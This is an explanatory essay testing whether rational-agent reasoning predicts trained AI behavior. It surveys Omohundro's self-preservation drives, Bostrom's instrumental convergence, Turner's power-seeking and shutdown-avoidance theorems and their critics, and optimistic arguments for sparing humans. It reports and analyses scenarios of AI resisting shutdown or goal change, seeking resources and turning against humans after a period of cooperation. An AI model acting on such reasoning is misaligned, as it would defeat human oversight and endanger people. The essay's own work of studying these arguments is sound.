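# Whether far-future rational-agent reasoning predicts the behavior of trained AI systems

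## How a prediction is drawn from an ideal agent

Many forecasts about advanced AI start from an ideal agent, an imagined decision-maker with consistent preferences that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The forecaster assumes that a future AI system will resemble such an agent, works out what the agent would conclude about the distant future, and predicts that the system will act on that conclusion. Writers who fear that AI will seize power argue this way, and so do some who expect AI to keep humans alive for its own purposes. Other researchers reject the method because they think an AI system's behavior comes from its training and that an ideal agent's conclusions are a poor guide to it.

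The simplest example is a chess-playing robot. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a robot that values nothing except winning at chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, and a future without games has very low utility by its own standard, so it would act to prevent being turned off. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that if the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, since nothing in its utility function gives murder a negative weight. Nobody has to program self-defense into the robot, because the argument needs only its goal, the assumption that it maximizes utility and the fact that unplugged robots win no games. Omohundro also thought the same pressures would apply however the machine was built, whether with neural networks,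 theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the probability of an outcome if the agent chooses A, and U is the outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The entry's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

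If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would yield 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the recommended choice would now be to leave it. To predict an agent's choices under uncertainty, a forecaster therefore needs to know the sizes of the gaps between its utilities as well as the order of its preferences.

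A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Suppose the chess robot values each win at 1 and expects 1,000 more wins if it stays on and none otherwise. If guarding the plug raises its chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9, then guarding the plug is worth (0.9 − 0.5) × 1,000 = 400, even though the robot doesn't value plugs or survival for their own sake. The calculation would have the same form if the robot's goal were to count grains of sand instead of winning games. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any final goals. It is an assumption about how an agent chooses means.

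A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1. An agent multiplies the value of an outcome by this number once for each year (or step) it must wait for the outcome. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a win ten years away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a win today, and a win a century away is worth about 0.00003 of one.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead outcomes still affect what it does. If the robot wins one game a year forever and discounts at 0.9 per year, the whole series is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the first 44 wins supply 99 percent of that. At 0.99, the series is worth 100, and it takes about 460 wins to reach the same share. A goal can also limit the horizon, since a robot that wants only to win its current game places no value on the years after it.

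AI researchers also use "time horizon" in a different sense, as a measure of ability. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines it as the highest task difficulty at which a system still succeeds about half the time, with difficulty measured by how long a skilled human needs. On a suite of software tasks, it was about sixteen hours in May 2026. A system could finish work that takes a skilled human sixteen hours and still give no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

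### Five premises

Omohundro can derive the chess robot's behavior from its goal because he stipulates every step in between. For a real system, a forecaster has to establish those steps, which can be divided into five premises.

- *Goals.* Stable final goals describe the system well. If a system pursues one thing in the morning and the opposite in the afternoon, depending on how someone phrased a request, there is nothing to project into the far future.
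- *Horizon.* Distant outcomes carry weight in those goals. The case for self-preservation that the philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, sets out begins with a final goal that extends some way into the future, and it has no grip on an agent without one.
- *Reasoning.* The system draws the far-future conclusion. For the chess robot this takes two or three steps. Arguments about what an AI should want in a million years take many more, and a system might never start on them or might come out somewhere else.
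- *Action.* The conclusion decides what the system does. A student can write a perfect exam answer about the chess robot and then go to lunch without guarding any plugs. In the same way a system might produce the argument on request while its behavior depends on other things.
- *Convergence.* Most goals lead to the same conclusion, so the forecaster need not know which goals the system has.

An agent that discounts the future steeply may still gather resources indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, an agent would not give up one win today for a hundred wins a century from now, which are worth about 0.003 of a win to it today. But Bostrom considers an agent that sends out space probes. Discounting shrinks the present value of the resources needed to launch a probe in 100 million years by the same factor as the present value of what the probe would bring back. Each launch can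 therefore be worthwhile when it happens, with no sacrifice now for the sake of the remote future. Discounting matters most when an agent must give up resources long before it benefits.

Unlike the other four premises, convergence is unnecessary if the forecaster already knows the agent's goal. Bostrom lists other ways to predict a very capable system. If its designers can reliably install a goal, one can expect the system to pursue it. If engineers copy the system from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. A forecaster who lacks both kinds of knowledge can use Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence and look for instrumental goals that serve almost any final goal. Bostrom writes that this predicts the kinds of things an agent will pursue but not its specific actions, because a superintelligence could find plans that no human would think of.

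In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first, but an agent may have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them. In this report's terms, Convergence can be true of a wide range of goals while Goals or Action fails for a particular AI system.

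### Literal and as-if readings

On the literal reading, "the system maximizes expected utility" means that something inside the system represents distant outcomes, weighs them and selects the action. On the as-if reading, it means only that the system behaves as though this happened, whatever goes on inside. The as-if reading drops the premise Reasoning and weakens Action to the claim that the system's behavior matches the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion produced the behavior.

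Economists have long relied on as-if claims. Critics objected that businessmen do not and cannot calculate the way the theory of maximum returns assumes. Friedman (1953) replied that asking businessmen how they decide tests the theory about as well as asking octogenarians how they account for their long life, and that the relevant evidence is what firms do in the market. He made the same point about expert billiard players, whose shots look like the output of rapid calculation from formulas (passage reprinted by Evonomics). Confidence that the formulas predict their shots comes from the belief that players who could not reach essentially the same result would not be experts, not from a belief that they do the calculations.

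The argument depends on that last step, which shows that the as-if reading must replace Reasoning with some pressure that makes behavior match the ideal agent's. A theorem alone cannot supply that pressure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, in the version Levine states, that if an agent's preferences among lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, then the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The theorem does not establish whether any given machine has such preferences.

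Omohundro and Levine both propose pressures that might make a system behave like an ideal agent. Omohundro points to competitors, who can take money from an agent whose preferences run in a circle (a money pump), to natural selection among species, and to self-improvement, in which a system inspects its own design and removes inconsistencies. Levine adds reinforcement learning, which scores a system's actions with a numerical reward. Omohundro concedes that competitors and natural selection act only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, so he relies on self-inspection to remove the rest. A billiard player gets a correction with every missed shot, but no laboratory can wait a thousand years to see how a plan turned out. To forecast that far ahead by treating a system as if it were an ideal agent, we need either a pressure that acts on such long-term plans or a reason to think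 that habits formed on short tasks will extend to long ones.

Predicting a system's behavior this way also requires knowing which utility function it behaves as if it had. In *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, Harris notes that a system can maximize expected utility without containing explicit utilities or probabilities. This also makes the description easy to satisfy. Any system counts as a maximizer if we assign positive utility to the outcome it expects to bring about and 0 to every other outcome, but an observer still cannot predict what it will do next. Knowing how engineers trained the system could narrow the choice of utility function, but Harris adds that the prediction may then come from the assumptions about training rather than from the utility function.

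Observing the system helps only to a limited extent. Levine reports that, without further assumptions, the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for systems assumed to be competent. Their past decisions narrow what they will do in a new environment to a range of possibilities.

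### Explaining behavior by its end or by its history

If a real machine guards its plug, one might explain the behavior by the end it serves (the machine does so to win more games) or by its history (guarding the plug earned reward during training).

Explanations that appeal to goals have long been disputed in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists several objections from the biologist Ernst Mayr, including that such explanations seem to require backwards causation, with a future outcome producing a present trait. This objection is easy to answer for an agent that plans, because the robot's present expectation of next year's games causes its behavior now, and the games themselves don't have to. However, this answer depends on the literal reading, because it assumes that the expectation exists somewhere in the machine.

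If a system has no expectations, something else has to explain its purpose. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and colleagues proposed feedback. An animal that holds its body temperature constant, or a machine that holds its course, corrects each deviation as it arises, and they took its purpose to be nothing more than this correction. The philosopher Larry Wright instead explained function by origin. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. After Darwin, this explanation refers to the past rather than to a future goal, since it means that earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners left descendants.

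In *Selection by consequences*, the psychologist Skinner (1984) treated natural selection and learning by reinforcement as the same kind of causation, in which the consequences of earlier behavior determine which behavior persists. Skinner thought this kind of causation occurred only in living things and in machines that living things make. He also thought that behavior produced by natural selection worked well only in circumstances like those that had selected it.

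A thermostat shows why the choice of explanation affects a forecast. "It is trying to keep the room warm" and "its builders connected it to switch on the heater below 20 degrees" give the same predictions as long as the wiring stays the same. Levine imagines connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead. The thermostat then cools the room, and keeps cooling it as the temperature falls. Anyone who had predicted its behavior from the goal of warming the room would have expected it to look for another way to heat it. The two explanations give different predictions when conditions change, and conditions in the far future will be very different from today's.

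A system's behavior can be explained both by how it was trained and by the goals it pursues. Natural selection produced human beings, who make plans for their grandchildren. If training likewise produces a system that plans for distant goals, its training explains why it makes plans at all, and what it then does is explained by those goals.

### How a language model is made

Most of the current argument concerns language models, which are first trained on text. Engineers take a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and feed it passages from a huge collection of writing. For each passage, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Gradient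 descent then lowers the error through many small changes to the parameters. Levine calls the result a base model. It continues any text it receives, such as a sermon or a ransom note, with more of the same kind of text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers collect examples of good answers to requests and train the network to predict those answers, much as it learned to predict other text. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and the model is trained to give more answers of the kind they prefer. Levine also mentions a newer stage, character training, which shapes the model's personality and values. Together, these stages produce a persona, which is the character the model plays by default, including its habits and stated values.

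The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, mainly mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores. Companies combine and repeat these stages in different ways.

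The finished model carries out a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Omohundro could stipulate the chess robot's utility function. The engineers who train a language model write rules for scoring its answers, but they never specify how much each possible future of the world is worth. Levine cautions that systems that learn from a reward often do not go on to seek it, especially in settings unlike the ones they trained in, so a forecaster can't assume that the scoring rule is the model's goal. Anyone who wants to apply the chess-robot argument to a language model has to infer the model's utility function first.

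## The pessimistic argument: power helps with almost any goal

The premise Convergence goes back to Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly every goal calls for some of the same means. He expected all advanced AI systems to show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would normally call that a drive.

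Bostrom's own version begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a system could outthink every human and still care only about calculating the decimals of pi. If the thesis is right, we can't expect a system to become kind simply because it becomes more intelligent. But the thesis only concerns which goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce.

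### Why a modest goal could lead to unlimited resources

Bostrom names five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: surviving, keeping that goal unchanged, thinking better, improving its technology and acquiring more resources. The chess robot illustrates goal preservation as well as survival. If someone rewired it to value checkers instead, it would win fewer games of chess, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the rewiring.

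Bostrom acknowledges several exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that trading partners can trust it. An agent with reliable advisers might not need more intelligence. An agent might also stop needing some of the intelligence it has, as the sea squirt larva does when it attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its own brain.

The case for acquiring resources is the most worrying for humans, and Bostrom thinks it applies even to agents with small ambitions. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake. If it is already 99.9 percent sure, another check can add at most 0.001 to its probability of success. An agent that values nothing else and loses nothing by checking would still check, and extra resources would let it keep doing so. An agent that cares only about its home planet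 could also use distant matter to build computers and defenses for that planet.

This argument depends on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom expects mature technology to make this possible, because a single self-reproducing space probe could start an expansion that then continues by itself. He concludes that a superintelligence without serious rivals would have a reason to gather resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals. Humans are made of usable matter and might also pose a threat. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could cooperate with humans for years, then turn against them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

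Bostrom limits this conclusion to agents in a strong position. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily gather and use resources, or for one that competes with equals. He adds that uncertainty about possible rivals complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

### Strange drives in a mature system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a bleaker version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They think an AI would most likely end up with a whole collection of preferences rather than a tidy goal installed by engineers, such as calculating pi. In the supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors. Such preferences all produce a red barn during training but could produce something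 else in a more capable AI or a different environment.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare AI training with evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to reproduce but didn't make most people want as many children as possible. They once ran an informal online poll asking whether people would pay a superbeing one dollar to give one of their chromosomes to each of a million children. Genetically, this equals having about 21,700 children, yet nearly half of the roughly 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously, but it illustrates what they mean by a drive that is related to the training target without matching it.

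Proponents of the pessimistic argument agree with many of their critics that training explains why today's chatbots are friendly. They describe this friendliness as a balance among many internal mechanisms and expect the balance to shift as a system becomes smarter and gains control over its surroundings.

Reflection is part of the argument that an AI would shift toward a world without humans. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* says that a capable AI will notice conflicts among its preferences and resolve them, but can judge only by the preferences it already has. Almost any goal gives it a reason to improve if it keeps making bad predictions about biology. But if it likes baking cheesecakes 300 meters tall, it will judge that preference good because it leads to enormous cheesecakes. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* says that an AI that doesn't care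 about human welfare probably doesn't care about coming to care about it either. Even an appealing trait such as curiosity might disappear, because the AI could replace the impulse with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. On this view, the AI eventually settles into preferences that hardly change.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the mature system cares about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things, and that keeping humans alive and free is not the best way to achieve any of them. The system would benefit from more matter and energy. It would also have an urgent reason to stop humans, who might at any time build another superintelligence that it would have to share the universe with. It needn't hate anyone to cause human extinction, which *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes as a side effect.

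This argument requires the system to have at least some preferences that more resources can always serve. A liking for bright colors has no obvious limit, whereas a liking for one person's approving looks might be easy to satisfy. The messiness of trained drives therefore helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case, since a system with thousands of preferences needs only a few open-ended ones to make distant galaxies worth having. Nor does the system need consistent goals today, because they expect reflection to supply the premises Goals and Horizon later.

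Yudkowsky and Soares also insist that reflection is highly unpredictable. They compare it to the way some people trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six. If small accidents can lead a system to very different final preferences, it is hard to say what share of those preferences would include a place for humans. They concede that an AI could care deeply about us, but they consider this a rare exception. The argument then depends on how rare such exceptions are, and a well-known mathematical result seems to offer a way to count them.

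### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, try to replace Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" with something provable. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. Later rewards are discounted by a discount factor, γ (gamma). A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total. They use optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents.

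The example is a small map with eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut itself down, and it can never go back. Each room has an entrance, a top and a bottom. In the right room, the agent can move between the top and the bottom or stay at either indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay at the bottom, but if it visits the top, it must return to the bottom on the next step. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.

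Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They consider many possible reward functions, find the best discounted total an agent could earn from a given state under each one, and take the average. In symbols,

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the best achievable total from state s and R(s) is the reward for being in s already. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it now stands. The fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

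Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in shutdown has no choice, so it can expect 1/2 per step. An agent at the bottom of the right room can pick the better of two states and stay there, and the expected maximum of two such numbers is 2/3. An agent at the bottom of the left room can move to the top if the top is better, but it must then come back, so it has a choice only on every other step and its expected reward alternates between 2/3 and 1/2.

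| Position | Power | Power when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Bottom of the left room | (2/3 + γ/2) ÷ (1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Bottom of the right room | 2/3 | 0.67 |

These averages depend on the distribution we draw the rewards from. If we knew that only shutdown carried a reward, shutdown would be the most powerful state. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every relabeling of it, meaning every way to reassign the same rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whichever function we start from, at least as many relabelings favor it as favor the alternative.

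In the simplest case, one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have a reward of 0. This gives eight relabelings, one for each state that could hold the reward. Three put the reward in the left room and make left the best choice, three do the same for the right room, and one makes shutdown the best choice. The last puts the reward at the start, where the agent has already collected it, so all three choices are equally good.

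At least as many reward assignments favor the right room as the left. Whenever left is the better choice, swapping the rewards at matching positions in the two rooms (entrance, top and bottom) makes right the better choice, because the right room then offers everything the left room offered before. Each assignment that favors left is therefore matched by one that favors right.

Some reward functions that favor going right have no such partner, because they still favor right after the exchange. For example, a reward function might give 1 at the top of the right room, 0.9 at the bottom of the left room, and 0 everywhere else. The agent should go right and stay at the top. After the exchange, the 1 is at the top of the left room, where the agent can be only half the time, and the 0.9 is at the bottom of the right room, where it can stay. The agent should still go right unless it discounts very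 steeply.

### From the map to shutdown

In realistic environments, one region rarely contains an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further result for agents that maximize their average reward per step over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Rewards earned along the way don't affect this average, so only where the agent ends up matters. Shutdown is usually just one of many places to end up, so for most relabelings the best place is somewhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other arrangements. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's normal score.

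The discount factor strongly affects such results. Turner's plain-language account of the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, includes a game in which the agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. With independent random rewards, an agent that looks only one step ahead is as likely to prefer candy as waiting. For an agent that cares almost entirely about the long run, waiting is best under two thirds of the reward functions. The mathematical argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown is therefore strongest when Horizon holds completely, but it gives no reason to believe that premise.

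Even in these models, more power is not always better. The same post describes an environment in which a dead end is better than a path with one more choice under about 91 percent of reward functions drawn from a particular skewed distribution. What counts as a useful means also depends on the agent's abilities. Most people who had to reach a random point on Earth quickly would drive to an airport first, but someone with a jet that could take off from anywhere would not. A superintelligence might likewise not need means that look indispensable to us.

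Turner and colleagues acknowledged further limits. They assumed the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complex settings. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but they had no formal account of when seeking power takes power from others. Their proof covers keeping options open and staying switched on, but not taking control of a planet.

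### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any price

Thorstad distinguishes between what would help a goal and what an agent will pursue. Money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. A prediction that AI will disempower humanity needs an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

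Shutdown avoidance alone doesn't establish this stronger claim, because it doesn't explain why an agent would plan to take over. An agent that already has such a plan has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, which explains why the off switch might fail. Power in the theorem's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to save whales, for example.

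Thorstad also considers whether imperfect training could supply the missing motive. He grants that some misalignment is almost certain, but an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values some other goal enough to outweigh it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumors because its makers told it to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad put this scenario to an older language model, GPT-4o, and it refused on moral grounds. He sees this as a sign that systems with broad knowledge of human morality are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. He adds that known cases of training gone wrong, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, mostly involve very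 simple systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply elsewhere in their supplement that learning facts about the word "kindness" helps a model predict text but doesn't make it steer toward kindness in the way we mean it. The GPT-4o conversation can't settle this disagreement. It is good evidence that the model knew the right answer to Russell's example, but weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do with real laboratories under its control. The reply, however, gives no reason to think that a model that knows what kindness is will ignore it. Both sides need evidence about the premise Action.

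### What a count of relabelings leaves out

Thorstad's most original objection modifies the map. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains a copy of each room, so the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If Dreamland has 100 states and the rooms contain only three other places to stay, a patient agent's favorite place will be in Dreamland under roughly 97 percent of relabelings.

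If the count is reliable, engineers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, which is hard to believe. The natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this response but points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If a hundred sheep-counting states can amount to one option, then we learn little about an agent's behavior from a model that represents shutdown as one state and the rest of the world as many, because the result depends partly on how finely the modeler divided up the world.

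His other objection would apply even to a perfect map. Suppose an agent on the original map values shutdown at 3, the start and both room entrances at 0, the other two left states at 2 each, and the other two right states at 1 each. It earns 3 per step in shutdown and at most 2 per step anywhere else, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with a 1 in the right room, the agent goes right, and if we instead swap the 3 with a 2 in the left room, it goes left.

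There are 1,680 ways to distribute these eight numbers over the eight states. For an agent that maximizes its average reward, the right room is best in 681 of them, the left room in 417 and shutdown in 321, while the remaining 261 are ties. So shutdown is the sole best option in fewer than one case in five. But this agent has the list we started with, not one drawn at random from the 1,680, and with that list it will always switch itself off.

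The count would still be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other lists. Thorstad doubts this. He imagines a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a mugger, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions increases the number of relabelings that produce a criminal, but it hardly makes the person more likely to be one.

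The objection refutes any direct inference from "most relabelings" to "most likely", but it doesn't show that an AI system will probably have harmless values. We know from long experience how people usually turn out, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent systems. Thorstad assumes a system with a considerable ability to learn values and a reasonably good training environment, while Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods produce values nobody can foresee. They disagree about training, which the theorem doesn't model.

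### How much convergence can predict

Other philosophers have studied convergence without relying on the reinforcement learning model. Dmitri Gallow, in "Instrumental divergence", argues that a few weak constraints on what artificial agents may desire leave very few convergent goals. Thorstad reports that Gallow agrees superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but denies that this gives them a reason to disempower humans, since a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options. An agent could also prefer to keep an option without doing everything possible to preserve it.

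Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the pessimists. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he notes that the earlier theorems assume the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random in a way meant to represent complete ignorance. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as one that shuffles the same utilities among the outcomes, and every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability.

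Within this framework, Tarsney shows that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions, though to different degrees, so there is some truth in the thesis. He also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. A fortune and a seat in parliament each help with many projects, and which of them gives you more power depends on what you want to do. When an agent's options are like these, we can't predict which one it will take just from knowing that it seeks power.

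Tarsney finds convergence more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked, so no other option could serve it better, whatever its utility function. This finding fits Bostrom's emphasis on a superintelligence without rivals. It also means that convergence gives little guidance about the years before any system has a good chance of such power, when people could still correct a mistake.

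Tarsney's results assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he is skeptical of the usual arguments that any sufficiently optimized agent must do so. He is also unsure whether bad default tendencies will be hard to train out of AI systems.

### Turner's change of mind and the extension to trained agents

Turner, the theorem's lead author, concluded from it in the abstract of his doctoral thesis that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most agent goals conflict with ours (Turner, 2022). In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but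 in training it is a signal that changes the network. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) saw too little evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone directing them toward large-scale tasks, though he remained worried about people who deliberately build autonomous agents.

Turner hasn't retracted the mathematics, and two later results repair parts of it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It considers decision-makers that range from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. The result depends on whether changing a decision-maker's target can redirect it toward different outcomes. For example, if a clumsy robot usually fetches whichever object we name, and one object is in the left room and five are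 in the right, most instructions will usually send it to the right. This makes the theorem relevant to imperfect systems, but as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the result still concerns tendencies across a space of goals and establishes nothing about any particular agent.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed the gap between rewards and learned goals in 2023. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training and ask which goals fit the rewards it received. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for clean floors and never switch it off while it is learning. The rewards are then equally compatible with goals that rank being switched off anywhere from very high to very low. Krakovna and Kramar argue that if the robot has learned one of these goals and then faces shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, it will probably act to avoid it. The reason is again that shutdown is one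 outcome and the alternatives are many.

This is the best available answer to Thorstad's point about relabelings, because it counts only goals that training could have produced. But it assumes that training leaves a system's preferences in unfamiliar cases close to uniformly random, and there are reasons to doubt this. Engineers can include shutdown requests among the training tasks, which removes many of the goals that favor resistance. A network might also extend what it has learned to new cases in some regular way, which could make resistance more or less likely. *The Veto Variable* describes whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all as an open empirical question.

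## The optimistic argument: reasons for a selfish AI to keep humans alive

Bostrom's pi-calculating system turns against humans as soon as it expects to calculate more digits without them. Some optimists also start from an ideal agent that cares nothing for human welfare, and they share the same premises about goals, reasoning and action. They differ mainly in how useful they think humans would be to the agent, and argue that it would get more of what it wants by keeping humans alive.

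Turchin (2021) addresses *Message to Any Future AI* to future AI systems, which he expects to read whatever people have written about AI. He tries to persuade even an AI that wants only paperclips to keep humans alive. To find the net value of doing so, he adds the value of pleasing anyone who might be running our world as a simulation, the value of any other use for humans, and the benefit of honoring tacit agreements with distant agents. He then subtracts the benefit of removing humans as a threat and the value of their atoms and habitat. The AI keeps humans alive if the total is positive.

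### Dependence and backup

The oldest argument of this kind comes from the English writer Samuel Butler. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he supposed that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes this letter as its starting point. Butler's comparison is less comforting than he meant it to be, because people depend on chickens and keep billions of them in whatever conditions suit people.

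Butler's machines needed humans to build and repair them, but a superintelligence with robots might not. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) gives a version of the argument that doesn't require humans to be irreplaceable. Thompson imagines an AI that is better than humans at everything, including producing zinc. Its computing power might still be worth more when it designs nanomachines, so it could gain by leaving the zinc to humans, which economists call comparative advantage. The argument holds only while humans cost less to keep than the simplest robot that could do the same job on the same land.

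The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that humans could also serve as a backup. If all the machines disappeared, people would eventually build superintelligence again, because building machines is in their nature. Vinge also thought it would be very hard for machines to stop depending on living things entirely.

An AI would value this backup only if it cared about what happened after its own destruction, possibly many centuries later, and expected the rebuilt machines to share its goals. A paperclip maximizer gains nothing if the survivors build a machine that collects stamps, and hidden copies of its own program on distant moons would be a better backup. Yudkowsky and Soares also give our ability to build a new superintelligence as an urgent reason for an AI to get rid of us.

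### Option value and the price of human atoms

An AI that spares humanity can still kill everyone later, but it can't undo that choice. Turchin thinks this gives the AI a reason to wait, since it will know far more in the future and might discover a use for humans. The AI would then weigh the chance of such a discovery against what it would lose by waiting, which Turchin tries to show is almost nothing.

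He estimates that an efficient space station would need about 10 tons of material per person, or roughly 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much and makes up only about half of the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system, so housing everyone would take less than one part in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) of that material. A one-in-a-million chance that humans will someday add a ten-thousandth to the AI's output would be enough to justify keeping them, because the expected gain of 10⁻¹⁰ is larger than the fraction of material used.

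Turchin wants the AI to devote a millionth of its resources to treating humans well, which is 100,000 times what the station would require. An AI that controlled a galaxy would then give humanity the energy of about 100,000 stars.

A selfish AI might not keep humans alive even though doing so would take few resources, because a maximizer cares about small amounts. Like the agent that kept recounting its 32 paperclips, it wouldn't give away a millionth of a galaxy just because the loss is small. Turchin recognizes that he is comparing two very small quantities, so the forecast depends on which is larger.

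The calculation also assumes that everyone leaves the Earth. An AI that wanted to surround the Sun with solar collectors as quickly as possible might take the planet apart for material. Turchin hopes that the Earth's gravity would make asteroids easier to mine and that an unusual planet would be worth keeping for the information it holds, but he concedes that leaving it intact early on would require the largest sacrifice of any option.

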